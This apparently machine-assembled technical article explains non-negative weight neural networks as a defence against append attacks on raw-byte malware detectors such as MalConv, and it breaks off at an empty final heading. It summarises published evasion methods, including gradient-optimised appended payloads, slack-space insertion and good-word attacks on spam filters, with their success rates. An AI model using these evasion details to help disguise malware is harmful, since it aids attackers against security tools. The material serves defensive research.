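# Non-negative weight neural networks for byte-level malware detection

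## Raw-byte malware detectors and the append attack

A non-negative weight neural network is trained with its weights kept at zero or above. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) proposed this constraint as a defence for malware detectors in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. It targets one kind of evasion, in which an attacker adds harmless-looking content to a malicious program until the detector classifies the whole file as benign.

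The defence applies to static detectors, which classify a file from its contents without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an instrumented virtual machine and records its behaviour. This takes far more computing and can fail when malware detects the virtual machine and behaves differently. A raw-byte detector is a static detector that takes the file's byte sequence as input, with no hand-chosen features. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, introduced MalConv, the convolutional neural network that the research below mostly relies on.

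### The layout of a Windows executable

Windows programs and shared libraries use the Portable Executable (PE) format. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018), which introduced a public malware dataset of the same name, describes the format. A PE file opens with headers that give the type of machine, the number of sections, the size of the code and the address of the first instruction to run. A section table then gives the name, position and size of each section. The sections come next. By convention, .text holds code, .data holds global variables, and other sections hold constants, icons and fonts. The Windows loader maps the sections into memory as the table directs. It does not map bytes after the end of the last section, so the program runs the same with or without them.

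Most of the rest of the file cannot be edited safely. Instructions and headers refer to exact positions elsewhere in the file, so one wrong byte can break the program or stop it from loading. Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Malware Binaries* that even inserting bytes into an existing section requires matching changes to the header and the section table. In a photograph, by contrast, an attacker can change any pixel slightly without breaking the image.

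An attacker can still use a few places in the file. One is debug information, which serves only developers. Another is slack, the gaps that compilers leave between sections because each section's size on disk is rounded up to a fixed multiple. An attacker can also add a new section that the code never uses, or put bytes at the end of the file. An additive attack is an evasion attempt that only adds content and doesn't remove or change anything the detector already saw. An append attack is an additive attack that puts the new bytes at the end of the file or in an added, unused section.

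A defender could try to strip such additions before scanning. Kolosnjaji and colleagues say that inspecting the header or section table reveals the simplest ones. Fleshman and colleagues answer that malware authors can obfuscate an unused section well enough to make it hard to recognise as unused.

### Why researchers wanted a detector without hand-made features

Traditional antivirus products rely on signatures, hand-written rules that each match a small family of malware and usually miss anything new. Machine learning can generalise further, but someone normally has to list the features and write a program to extract them. Raff and colleagues argued that parsing malicious files takes a good deal of expert work, because malware often violates the file format's specification and exploits bugs in software that reads it. The work is also never finished, because attackers keep changing their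 methods. Neural networks had already learned their own features from raw images, audio and text, and Raff and colleagues wanted to see how much of the malware problem a network could solve in the same way.

An older method also uses bytes without parsing the file. It records which short byte sequences, or n-grams, occur in the file. Each feature requires an exact match, so changing a single byte can remove it.

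Executables are hard for a neural network to learn from. A file can be two million bytes long, and the network gets only one label, malicious or benign, for the whole sequence. The same byte value can be part of an instruction, a letter of text or a pixel in an icon. Position also means little, because almost everything can move if the pointers are updated to match. The exception is the old MS-DOS header at the start of the file, which ends with a pointer to the PE header.

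### MalConv layer by layer

**Input.** MalConv reads roughly the first 2 MB of a file and ignores the rest. If a file is shorter, MalConv fills the remaining input with a padding value outside the range of real bytes. In Fleshman and colleagues' version, the input is 2,100,000 symbols long and the padding value is 256, since real bytes run from 0 to 255.

A learned embedding table turns each symbol into a vector of 8 real numbers. Using the byte values directly would imply that byte 65 resembles byte 66 more than byte 200, which is false for machine code.

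**Gated convolution.** The network cuts the sequence into windows of 500 bytes that do not overlap. Write uₜ for the contents of window t, a list of 500 × 8 = 4,000 numbers. Each of 128 channels, indexed by k, computes two weighted sums of that list and multiplies the results. In the description by Kolosnjaji and colleagues this amounts to

hₖ(t) = ReLU(wₖ · uₜ + bₖ) × σ(vₖ · uₜ + cₖ)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The second factor is the gate: near 0 it suppresses the channel's response to the window, near 1 it lets the response through.

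**Global max pooling.** For each channel the network keeps only the largest output over all windows of the file:

pₖ = maxₜ hₖ(t)

Max pooling discards the position of the window with the highest activation, which suits files whose parts can move around. Raff and colleagues also tried averaging, which performed worse. An informative feature may occur only once in a file, and averaging dilutes it with thousands of uninformative windows. This matters most when someone has injected a small piece of malware into a normal program.

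The fully connected layers after pooling, called the head, combine the 128 pooled values into a score between 0 and 1. Kolosnjaji and colleagues treat a file as malware when the score is at least 0.5.

Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) emphasise in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* that this design limits how many windows can affect the score. A 2 MB file holds up to 4,195 windows, but each of the 128 channels keeps only one, so at most 128 windows can affect the score.

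MalConv is shallow because deeper networks, with up to 13 convolutional layers, used too much memory and scored worse. Models trained on separate chunks of a file reached up to 95% accuracy on the training data but only 65–80% on new files, since most chunks of a malicious program contain nothing malicious to learn from. Raff and colleagues report 134,632 trainable parameters for MalConv, while Anderson and Roth count roughly a million in their copy. Two convolutions with 128 channels and 4,000 inputs per window alone need 1,024,000 weights, so the larger figure fits the architecture described here.

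### Measures of accuracy, and how MalConv scores on them

Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of malicious files that a detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious. Lowering the score threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding false positive rate. AUC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, so it does not depend on a single threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly picked malicious file scores higher than a randomly picked benign one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

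Precision depends heavily on how rare malware is. If one file in a thousand is malicious, a detector with 92% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate will, among a million files, flag 920 of the 1,000 malicious ones and 999 benign ones, so its precision is just under 48%. This is why practitioners focus on very low false positive rates.

Raff and colleagues tested MalConv on two collections, one from public sources and one from an antivirus company. They measured balanced accuracy, which weights the malicious and benign classes equally regardless of size. After training on 400,000 files, MalConv reached 88.1% on the public collection and 89.6% on the company's. Training on about two million files took a month on eight graphics processors and raised the figures to 94.0% and 90.9%, with an AUC of about 0.98 on both. The n-gram model was still slightly more accurate on the company's files, at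 91.6%, but reached only 82.6% on the public ones. These figures are for clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on files that nobody has altered to fool the detector.

Decision trees trained on hand-made features still did slightly better than MalConv. Anderson and Roth computed 2,351 numbers per file from headers, imported functions, text strings and byte statistics, and trained gradient-boosted decision trees on them with default settings. On the same test files, at a false positive rate below 0.1%, the trees detected 92.99% of the malware and MalConv detected 92.2%. The trees took three hours to train on a laptop, after twenty hours of feature extraction, while MalConv took ten days on two graphics processors. Anderson and Roth call their dataset relatively easy because they labeled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had flagged it. The gap might be different on harder files.

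EMBER's hand-made features are still a common reference in 2025 and 2026. *RawMal-TF* (2025) presents a dataset of raw malware files but still runs them through the EMBER extraction pipeline. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) uses an extended version of the EMBER data in its experiments, and *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) describes EMBER as widely used, as a benchmark and a standard definition of features. A newer benchmark dataset, *EMBER2024* (2025), keeps the name. These papers are evidence about habits and convenience, not about how well a raw-byte detector trained on current malware would compare. Anderson and Roth's side-by-side test used files from 2017 and is too old to settle that question.

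### The good-word attack on spam filters

Additive attacks are older than raw-byte detectors. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, studied spammers who add words typical of legitimate email to their messages. One of the two filters they examined, naive Bayes, scores a message by adding up one term per word:

log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

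The filter adds a positive number for each word more common in spam and a negative number for each word more common in legitimate mail, then blocks the message if the sum passes a threshold. The spammer can leave the sales pitch unchanged and add words more common in legitimate mail until the sum falls below the threshold. The other filter, a maximum entropy model (a form of logistic regression), also uses weights and a threshold, but training sets the weights differently.

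The number of words this takes depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model and all its weights, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the verdicts. Lowd and Meek studied black-box spammers with and without the ability to send test messages. Those without it chose words that are frequent in ordinary English text but rare in spam, and needed 112 words to get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes and 149 for maximum entropy. With test messages, the numbers fell to 29 and 9, but this took more than 60,000 queries. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so much spam already contained them.

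The maximum entropy filter made fewer errors on ordinary mail but was the easier of the two to fool with queries, because it relied on a few words with large negative weights. Lowd and Meek found only one effective remedy, frequent retraining. It turns overused good words into ordinary ones and works as long as the defender retrains faster than spammers find new words.

Fleshman and colleagues place the append attack in this line of work. They also cite a survey of attacks on malicious PDF detectors, in which 9 of 10 studies assumed an attacker who only adds content to a file.

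### Append attacks on MalConv

A neural network has no list of good words to read off, so a white-box attacker uses the gradient, which measures how the score would change if each input number changed slightly. MalConv complicates this because it uses each byte to look up a vector in an embedding table, and a table lookup has no gradient. Two groups found similar workarounds in early 2018. Both computed the gradient for the 8-number vectors in the table, then converted the result back into real bytes.

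Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, start by appending random bytes, the payload. They look up the payload's vectors z and shift them repeatedly,

z ← z − ε · sign(∇ℓ)

where ℓ is the network's error relative to the desired answer "benign", ∇ℓ is its gradient and ε sets the size of the step. When the score drops below 0.5 they replace each shifted vector with the byte whose row in the embedding table lies nearest. The original program's bytes stay as they were. The payload measures 500 to 999 bytes, depending on the file's length, so that it completes the last partly filled window and then occupies a full one.

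The evasion rate is the share of previously detected malicious files that the detector labels benign after the attack. Kreuk and colleagues report a rate of 99.21%, or 98.83% with the sign-based step shown above. The attack still worked every time when they moved the payload from the end of the file into slack in the middle, provided the payload lined up with the windows. A payload made for one file fooled the detector in 75% of cases when they put it into another. In plots of the convolution's output for one file, the largest responses moved from the malicious code to the payload.

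The training data used by Kreuk and colleagues has a flaw, though. The malware lacked PE headers, while the benign files were ordinary programs that had them. A network can separate these classes by the presence of a header, and a detector that has learned this shortcut may be unusually easy to fool.

Kolosnjaji and colleagues choose a real byte at every step. For each appended byte, they draw a line from its current vector in the direction that lowers the score, then pick the byte whose vector is closest to that line, excluding any that lie in the wrong direction. They go through the payload up to 20 times. With 10,000 appended bytes, 60% of 200 malware samples evaded detection, while random bytes had little effect. Their detector was weak. It was trained on about half of a 13,195-file collection, accepted at most 1 MB of input, and used zeros as padding. They acknowledge that the small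 dataset and shorter input may have made evasion easier.

Suciu and colleagues tested whether these results would hold with better training. They trained MalConv on 12.5 million files ("Full") and on about 8,600 files sampled to be similar to Kolosnjaji and colleagues' collection ("Mini"), and also used a pretrained MalConv released with EMBER. Their own attack takes a single gradient step and maps the result to the nearest bytes. They tried it on 400 detected malware files per model.

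| Appended bytes | Evasion rate, Mini | Evasion rate, EMBER | Evasion rate, Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 13% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 18% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 26% | 52% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 33% | 71% |

The best-trained model was the easiest to evade. Suciu and colleagues suspect that with more data the network learns longer byte patterns, which makes a single gradient step more informative, but they did not test this separately. Random bytes never evaded detection. Bytes copied from the start of benign programs, the closest counterpart to good words, evaded the Mini model in up to 9% of cases and the Full model in 1%. Their reimplementation of Kolosnjaji and colleagues' attack failed on every file. The only difference they name is that their version used the special padding value where the original used zeros. Overwriting slack with the single-step method evaded the Full model in up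 to 28% of cases and changed about 1,100 bytes, but this attack is not additive because those bytes were already in the detector's input.

MalConv does not read bytes past its input limit, so appending has no effect on files that already exceed it. About 13% of the malware in a sample of 200 files did. The attack also transfers poorly between models. When Suciu and colleagues tested files that had fooled the EMBER model on the Full model, and the reverse, at most 2 in 400 evaded detection, so a black-box attacker gains little from running this single-step attack on a substitute model.

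Evasion rates vary from almost none of the files to almost all of them, depending on the training data and the details of the attack, so no single figure describes MalConv. Suciu and colleagues trace the weakness to the pooling layer, which picks the strongest windows from anywhere in the file, including the appended part. But pooling alone cannot lower a score, because an added window can only raise a channel's maximum or leave it unchanged, except where it displaces padding. If the score falls, some weight in the head must be negative, as the good words' weights were in the spam filter. Fleshman and colleagues, whose replication of Kreuk and colleagues' attack let 95.4% of files evade MalConv, set out to remove those negative weights.

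## Why non-negative weights stop added features from lowering a score

The effect of removing negative weights is easiest to see in a detector whose input is a list of features that a file either has or lacks, such as "imports a function that writes to the registry" or "contains this six-byte sequence". The input xᵢ is 1 if the file has feature i and 0 if it does not. An additive attack can only change zeros to ones, so if x describes the original file and x′ the file after the attack, then xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ for every i, which is written x ≤ x′.

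A detector is monotone if adding content to a file never lowers its malware score. Formally, x ≤ x′ always implies score(x) ≤ score(x′). Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, treat this as a security property. If a monotone detector flags a malicious file, it also flags every version an attacker can make by only adding content.

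### Logistic regression with non-negative weights

Logistic regression is the simplest model that can have this property. It computes

score(x) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

where each wᵢ is a weight, the bias b is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function. Suppose every weight is zero or positive. The attack then changes the sum inside the brackets by

Σ wᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)

Both factors in every term are zero or positive, so the sum cannot fall. The sigmoid is increasing, so the score cannot fall either. The bias can have any sign because it cancels out of the difference. The proof holds whatever the attacker knows and however many features they add, so it covers a white-box attacker with unlimited space.

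The bias must be negative for the detector to be useful. Fleshman and colleagues point out that the weighted features never sum to less than zero, so a bias of zero or more would make the detector label every file malware. With a negative bias, the detector flags a file when Σ wᵢxᵢ ≥ |b|, so |b| is the threshold for the total suspicious evidence. A file with no such evidence is labeled benign by default.

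Ordinary training would give negative weights to features typical of benign software. The non-negativity constraint stops those weights at zero. Benign features still help set the bias during training, but they contribute nothing to the score of a new file.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a detector has a bias of −1.0 and uses five features. Two are suspicious, with weights of +2.0 and +1.5, and three are typical of benign software, with weights of −1.2 each. Suppose retraining with non-negative weights leaves the suspicious weights unchanged, sets the benign weights to 0 and lowers the bias to −2.0. The bias has to fall because benign features can no longer offset suspicious ones in harmless files.

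| File | Unconstrained sum | Score | Non-negative sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware with both suspicious features | 2.5 | 0.92 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| The same malware with three benign features added | −1.1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Harmless installer with all five features | −1.1 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Malware with only the +1.5 feature | 0.5 | 0.62 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the attack succeeds against the unconstrained detector and has no effect on the non-negative one. But the non-negative detector also flags the harmless installer, which the unconstrained detector clears. The installer and the padded malware have the same features, so any detector that uses only these five must give them the same score. Adjusting the bias doesn't help, because a monotone detector that flags the original malware must also flag any file that has the same two features plus others. The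 defender needs an additional feature that the malware has and the installer lacks.

The last row shows a different drawback. Because its threshold is higher, the constrained detector misses a malicious file that has only weak evidence against it and that the unconstrained detector would have caught.

### Networks with several layers

The argument carries over to neural networks because a composition of non-decreasing functions is itself non-decreasing, as Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, note in their review of the theory. Each unit in the first hidden layer computes

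hⱼ = ReLU(Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ xᵢ + cⱼ)

If every weight Wⱼᵢ is zero or positive, adding features cannot lower the weighted sum. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so no hidden value falls, and the next layer's inputs are at least as large as before. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the output. The network must have a single output that measures maliciousness, because if separate benign and malicious outputs competed through a softmax, added content could raise the benign one.

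Fleshman and colleagues state a looser condition for networks, which requires only that the final layer's inputs and weights be non-negative. This isn't enough, because an earlier layer can still have negative weights. For example, take a hidden unit h = ReLU(A − C) with a final weight of +3. The final layer receives only non-negative values, yet adding feature C to a file that has A reduces h from 1 to 0 and lowers the score. Their implementation avoids this problem by applying the constraint to every layer.

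### Training by clipping

Training needs only one extra step. After each update by gradient descent, the program replaces any negative weight with zero:

w ← max(0, w − η · ∂L/∂w)

Here L is the training error and η is the step size. If a benign feature has a weight of 0.03 and the update would move it to −0.02, clipping sets it to 0. Later updates can make the weight positive again. Fleshman and colleagues used the built-in "NonNeg" option in the Keras library.

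Another way to enforce the constraint is to write each weight as w = eᶻ and let the training algorithm change z freely, as Sill did in *Monotonic Networks* in the late 1990s. An exponential is never exactly zero, so a benign feature would keep a small positive weight and count slightly as evidence that a file is malicious. Clipping produces exact zeros, which removes such features from the model. *Deep in the Bowel* used the same clipping step in a network that predicts gut chemistry from gut bacteria, and found that it made an already sparse network sparser.

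Standard methods draw about half of the starting weights below zero, and the first clipping step would set those to zero. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, tried taking the absolute values of the usual starting weights, which sped up training in his experiments with a softer version of the constraint. That version adds a penalty to the training error for each negative weight instead of forbidding it, so some negative weights can remain, and these may let an attacker lower the score by adding features. Kouzemtchenko also suspected that a later layer could multiply a small negative weight into a large one.

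### Rules that a monotone detector cannot learn

Kouzemtchenko describes the defence in terms of logical rules. A traditional malware detector might contain the rule

A and B and not C → malware

If a detector learns the rule "A and B without C → malware", an attacker whose program has A and B can evade it by adding C. Kouzemtchenko compares the search for adversarial changes to the search for rules of this form, and proposes a network that cannot learn them. A monotone detector that flags a file with A and B must still flag it when C is added. Such a detector can learn "A and B → malware", which produces false alarms on harmless files that also have C, or it can ignore the combination and miss the malware. He concedes that excluding such rules "even when they may be highly useful seems suboptimal".

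How much the exclusion weakens detection depends on how easily an attacker can add C. Incer and colleagues give the example of a digital signature from a trusted company, which is easy to strip from a program but hard to obtain for malware. A defender can record the opposite feature, D = "has no trusted signature", and use the rule "A and B and D → malware". This rule doesn't negate any of its features, so a monotone detector can learn it. The attacker cannot easily turn D off, and turning it on can only raise the malware score.

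Incer and colleagues sorted their features by the direction in which an attacker could easily change them. They could keep features that were hard to change or easy to change in only one direction, but they dropped those that were easy to change in both, such as the network addresses a program contacts. A raw-byte detector has no list of named features to sort, so the constraint treats everything an attacker might add as untrustworthy.

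### Rules that it can learn

Any yes-or-no rule that respects monotonicity is within reach of a non-negative ReLU network. Such a rule is called a monotone Boolean function. It is always possible to write one as a list of feature combinations, each sufficient for a malware verdict, joined by "or" and without any "not". For example:

(A and B) or (B and D and E) → malware

One hidden unit can represent each combination. For a combination T of k features, the unit is

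h = ReLU(Σ xᵢ − (k − 1)), summed over the features in T

If the file has all k features, the sum is k and the unit outputs 1. If any are missing, the sum is at most k − 1 and the unit outputs 0. The two units for the example are ReLU(A + B − 1) and ReLU(B + D + E − 2). The output layer sums the hidden units' outputs with weight 1 and adds a bias of −½, so the total is positive exactly when at least one combination is complete.

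All the weights in this construction are positive, but the biases are negative, so the biases must not be restricted to non-negative values. If they were, no ReLU would receive a negative sum, and the hidden layers would only add up their weighted inputs and biases.

Using one unit per combination can take far more units than necessary. The rule "at least 10 of these 20 features" has 184,756 minimal combinations, but logistic regression can express it with 20 equal weights and a bias. For some monotone rules, though, a non-negative network must be far larger than an unconstrained one. Mikulincer and Reichman (2022), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, studied networks of threshold units, which output 1 when their weighted sum reaches zero and 0 otherwise. They found a monotone function that an unconstrained network can approximate with a moderate number of units, while a non-negative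 network needs a number that grows exponentially with a power of the number of inputs. Their function comes from the theory of logic circuits and has little bearing on malware in practice.

### The convexity limit on graded inputs

With real-valued inputs, non-negative weights also limit a ReLU network to convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between two of their points. ReLU is itself convex, and Mikulincer and Reichman show that stacking ReLU layers with non-negative weights can produce only convex functions, whatever the size of the network. This applies to the value before the final sigmoid. Many monotone functions, such as the square root, are not convex. On the interval from 0 to 1, every such network differs from the square root by at least 1/8 somewhere.

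Suppose a detector uses two graded measures of suspicious activity. Files at (2, 0) and (0, 2) are benign, and a file at (1, 1) is malicious because only the mixture is dangerous. These labels are compatible with monotonicity, since none of the three points is at least as large as another in both measures. But (1, 1) lies halfway between the two benign points, so a convex function's value there is at most the average of its values at those points. If both benign files score below the threshold, the malicious file does too. This problem does not arise with presence-or-absence features, because no list of zeros and ones lies on a line between two others.

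Researchers have found several ways around the limit. Sill took the maximum within groups of units, which gives convex shapes, and then the minimum over the groups, which gives concave ones. He proved that this design can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes. Mikulincer and Reichman proved that four layers of threshold units can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded range. The previous construction needed more layers as the number of inputs grew.

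Sartor and colleagues extended the four-layer result to units that flatten out on only one side, as ReLU does, provided the layers alternate between ReLU and its mirror image, −ReLU(−z). They also proved it for plain ReLU networks of at least four layers whose weights are all zero or negative. Each layer of negative weights reverses the direction of an input's effect, so an even number of layers restores it. Non-negative weights are therefore sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary.

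### Where the idea came from

Fleshman and colleagues trace the study of additive adversaries to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which modelled spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. In the simplest version, each feature records whether a word is present, and the spammer can only add words, up to 20 per message. On one collection of 481 spam messages, a naive Bayes filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it.

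Instead of using monotonicity, the filter that Dalvi and colleagues proposed estimates how likely it is that a message started as ordinary spam and was then altered with the spammer's best disguise. It missed only 93 messages under the same attack, about as many as naive Bayes missed with no attack. The method assumes that the spammer's costs are known and that the spammer plays the expected strategy. When the researchers let the filter and the spammer keep adapting, their strategies never settled. Good words lost their value once spammers used them, then regained it when spammers stopped. A monotone filter needs no model of the spammer's strategy, but it gives up all evidence from good words.

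The constraint came from work with other aims. Sill wanted predictions of corporate bond ratings to respect prior knowledge, for instance that higher profits should not lower a firm's rating. Chorowski and Zurada (2015), in *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints*, wanted networks that people could interpret, and tested theirs on handwritten digits and news articles. Fleshman and colleagues adopted Chorowski and Zurada's technique for security.

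Several groups developed monotone malware detection at about the same time. Incer and colleagues published a decision-tree version in March 2018, three months before Kouzemtchenko's paper. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applied the principle to logs of a running program, so that more log entries can only raise the estimated probability of malware.

All these detectors assume that malware authors want their files to pass as benign and that no author of benign software wants it flagged. Dalvi and colleagues built this assumption into their game by giving the adversary a payoff of 20 for each spam message that gets through and nothing for a legitimate message that the filter blocks. A monotone detector offers no protection against someone who does want false alarms, such as a saboteur who plants suspicious content in another company's program. No useful detector could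 resist additions in both directions, because if added features could neither raise nor lower the score, every file would have the same score as an empty one.

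## When the guarantee holds in a raw-byte convolutional network

The proof for non-negative weights assumed that an additive attack can only raise the numbers in the detector's input. This is true by definition for a list of features, but MalConv reads byte values, and adding a byte doesn't raise any existing value. The guarantee therefore needs a different argument, based on global max pooling, and several conditions on how the network is built and where the attacker puts the new content. Fleshman and colleagues discuss two of these conditions, the single output and the padding value. The other conditions and the invented numerical examples below are deductions from the published architecture.

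### Replacing a byte can move the score either way

Byte values have no meaningful order. Write E(v) for the row of 8 numbers that MalConv's embedding table holds for byte value v. If an attacker replaces byte v at position i with byte v′, the weighted sum of channel k changes by

wₖ,ᵢ · (E(v′) − E(v))

where wₖ,ᵢ stands for the 8 weights that channel k applies at position i. This change can have either sign, even if every weight is zero or positive, because the difference between two rows of the table can have either sign. A non-negative embedding table doesn't help. Suppose the embedding had one number per byte instead of 8, with values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 for bytes A, B and C, and the weight were 1. Replacing A with B would raise the sum by 0.5, and replacing B with C would lower it by 0.3.

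Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2022) argue in *MAL2GCN* that the embedding layer makes it impossible to turn MalConv into a monotone function, even with non-negative embedding weights. This is their explanation for why three earlier studies evaded non-negative MalConv with appending attacks. Their own monotone detector reads a program's functions and the calls between them.

Non-negative weights give no assurance against attacks that replace bytes the network already reads, such as overwriting the slack between sections. An append attack instead adds new windows. Under max pooling, a new window can raise a filter's maximum but cannot lower it, whereas changing an existing window can do either.

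### Adding a window can only raise the pooled values

Suppose an attack adds some windows to a file and leaves all the existing ones as they were. The pooled value of channel k was pₖ, the largest output over the old windows. It is now

p′ₖ = max(pₖ, largest hₖ over the added windows) ≥ pₖ

A maximum over more items cannot be smaller. If the head is a single output with weights aₖ ≥ 0, the sum before the sigmoid changes by

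Σ aₖ (p′ₖ − pₖ) ≥ 0

so the malware score can't fall. A head with several layers behaves the same way if all its weights are non-negative and its activation functions never decrease.

The argument holds however a channel computes hₖ, provided that its output for a window depends only on that window's contents. So the embedding values, convolution weights and gate weights can all be negative. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) uses the same reasoning for sets of features extracted from Android apps.

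Max pooling also closes the gap in Fleshman and colleagues' looser condition, which constrains only the final layer. In MalConv, a subtraction such as ReLU(A − C) can happen only within a single 500-byte window. If C is in a different window from A, the output of A's window is unchanged, and the pooling layer still takes the maximum across windows.

A defender who only wants protection against added windows could therefore constrain the head alone. Such a detector could learn that patterns A and B without C within the same 500 bytes indicate malware, but it could not use C elsewhere in the file as evidence of harmlessness. Fleshman and colleagues constrained every layer, which removes more freedom than this argument requires, although the extra constraints help with padding.

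The guarantee fails with average pooling. If a channel outputs 0.8 and 0.4 for a file's two windows, the average is 0.6. Adding two windows with outputs of zero lowers the average to 0.3 but leaves the maximum at 0.8. Researchers at the antivirus company Avast used average pooling in a raw-byte network in 2018, so a non-negative head would not stop added content from lowering the averages in that network.

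### The head must have a single output

Many classifiers have one output per class and convert the outputs to probabilities with the softmax function. Let the malicious output be z_M = Σ aₖpₖ + b_M and the benign output be z_B = Σ cₖpₖ + b_B, with all the weights aₖ and cₖ non-negative. The malware probability is then

e^(z_M) / (e^(z_M) + e^(z_B)) = σ(z_M − z_B) = σ(Σ (aₖ − cₖ)pₖ + b_M − b_B)

The effective weight of channel k is aₖ − cₖ, which can be negative. For example, a channel with weights of 0.3 towards "malicious" and 1.5 towards "benign" has an effective weight of −1.2. An attacker can then keep the malicious evidence and add content that raises the benign output.

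With a softmax output, training can recover every negative weight that the constraint was supposed to forbid, because any real number is the difference of two non-negative numbers. Fleshman and colleagues cite Chorowski and Zurada's proof that a non-negative network with a softmax output has an equivalent unconstrained form. They conclude that there is little reason to expect non-negative weights to protect such a network, and use a sigmoid output instead.

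Versions of MalConv differ in their output function. Fleshman and colleagues describe MalConv with a sigmoid output. Three of them were also in the group that published a redesign, MalConv2, in 2021. That paper, *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection*, shows the original MalConv with a softmax output. Anderson and Roth state in the README for their own copy on Hugging Face that it "differs in a few subtle ways from the original".

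The public code for MalConv2, in FutureComputing4AI's repository for the paper *Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (2020), makes this mistake easy. The README calls the non-negative training option "faulty" because it permits a softmax output, and asks people not to use it. The output layer is therefore the first thing to check in any model labelled "non-negative MalConv", including the one that contestants attacked in a public evasion contest in 2019.

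If the head used batch normalisation, the guarantee would also require the learned factor γ to be zero or positive. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales a layer's values, then multiplies them by γ. Fleshman and colleagues left it unconstrained in their image classifiers, on the grounds that it amounts to rescaling the weights and changing the bias, but a negative γ reverses the effect of every weight before it. MalConv itself avoids this problem because it doesn't use batch normalisation, which Raff and colleagues found seemed to hinder training.

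### Padding must not count as evidence

In the max-pooling argument, a file is a collection of windows that grows when the attacker adds content. But MalConv's input has a fixed length of 4,200 windows, so an appended byte replaces a padding symbol. The objection about the embedding layer therefore applies again unless the padding is neutral.

The detector in this example takes at most three windows and has two channels. Its head has weights of 1 and 2 and a bias of −2.0.

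| Window | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First file window | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second file window | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Padding, before the attack | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Appended content, after the attack | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Before the attack, the pooled values are 0.9 and 0.6, so the sum is 0.9 + 2 × 0.6 − 2.0 = +0.1 and the detector flags the file. After the appended content replaces the padding, the pooled values are 0.9 and 0.4, so the sum is 0.9 + 2 × 0.4 − 2.0 = −0.3. The detector then classifies the file as benign, even though every weight in the head is positive and the windows from the original file haven't changed.

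Padding can take on this role during training. Fleshman and colleagues found that both MalConv and MalConv+ had learned to treat padding as slightly malicious, and they suspect this happened because the malicious files in their training set were smaller on average than the benign ones.

Max pooling limits the damage, because all full padding windows have identical contents and outputs, so one has the same effect as a thousand. If the example had a second padding window, the sum would stay at +0.1. A file of 600,000 bytes leaves 3,000 padding windows in MalConv's input, and an attacker has to add about 1.5 MB to replace them all.

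In the 2018 results, Fleshman and colleagues attribute the 0.6% of files that evaded MalConv+ to lost padding. This is puzzling because those files were small, and even after the attack roughly doubled their size, a fixed input of 2,100,000 symbols would still have had many full padding windows. The drop in score probably came from another source, such as the partly filled window at the end of the file, the header edits that a new section requires, or an implementation that used less padding.

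### A zero vector for padding is sometimes enough

Fleshman and colleagues propose fixing the padding value's row in the embedding table at zero, so that padding cannot have any predictive power. The designers of MalConv2 adopted this suggestion. With a zero vector the weights of a full padding window have nothing to multiply, but the biases remain:

hₖ(padding) = ReLU(bₖ) × σ(cₖ)

where bₖ and cₖ are now the biases of the convolution and of the gate. If bₖ is 0.6 and cₖ is 0, the padding window still produces an output of 0.3. When the embedding or the convolution can have negative weights, appended bytes may produce less than that, and the score can fall as it did in the example.

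A zero vector for padding is enough, however, when the embedding values, the convolution weights and the gate weights are all non-negative. No symbol's vector can then have an entry below zero, so replacing padding with a real byte can only raise the two weighted sums or leave them unchanged, whatever the biases are. The ReLU and the sigmoid never decrease as their inputs rise and are never negative, so their product cannot fall either.

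This also settles the dispute about the embedding layer. Kargarnovin and colleagues' claim is too strong as a general statement, because a network with an embedding layer can be monotone under appended bytes even though it isn't monotone under replaced ones. Fleshman and colleagues' proposed fix would work if their constraint on every layer included the embedding table.

The proof requires the ReLU. In the MalConv2 paper's diagram of the original network, the convolution's output is multiplied by the gate without first passing through a ReLU. The output can therefore be negative, in which case a larger gate value makes the product more negative. For instance, increasing the factors from −1.0 and 0.1 to −0.9 and 0.9 lowers the product from −0.1 to −0.81.

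Full padding windows have two simpler remedies, and neither restricts the embedding or the convolution. The pooling layer could ignore these windows, or the program could add one full padding window to every file, regardless of its length. Either way, the attacker can no longer change what full padding windows contribute.

### The last window of the file

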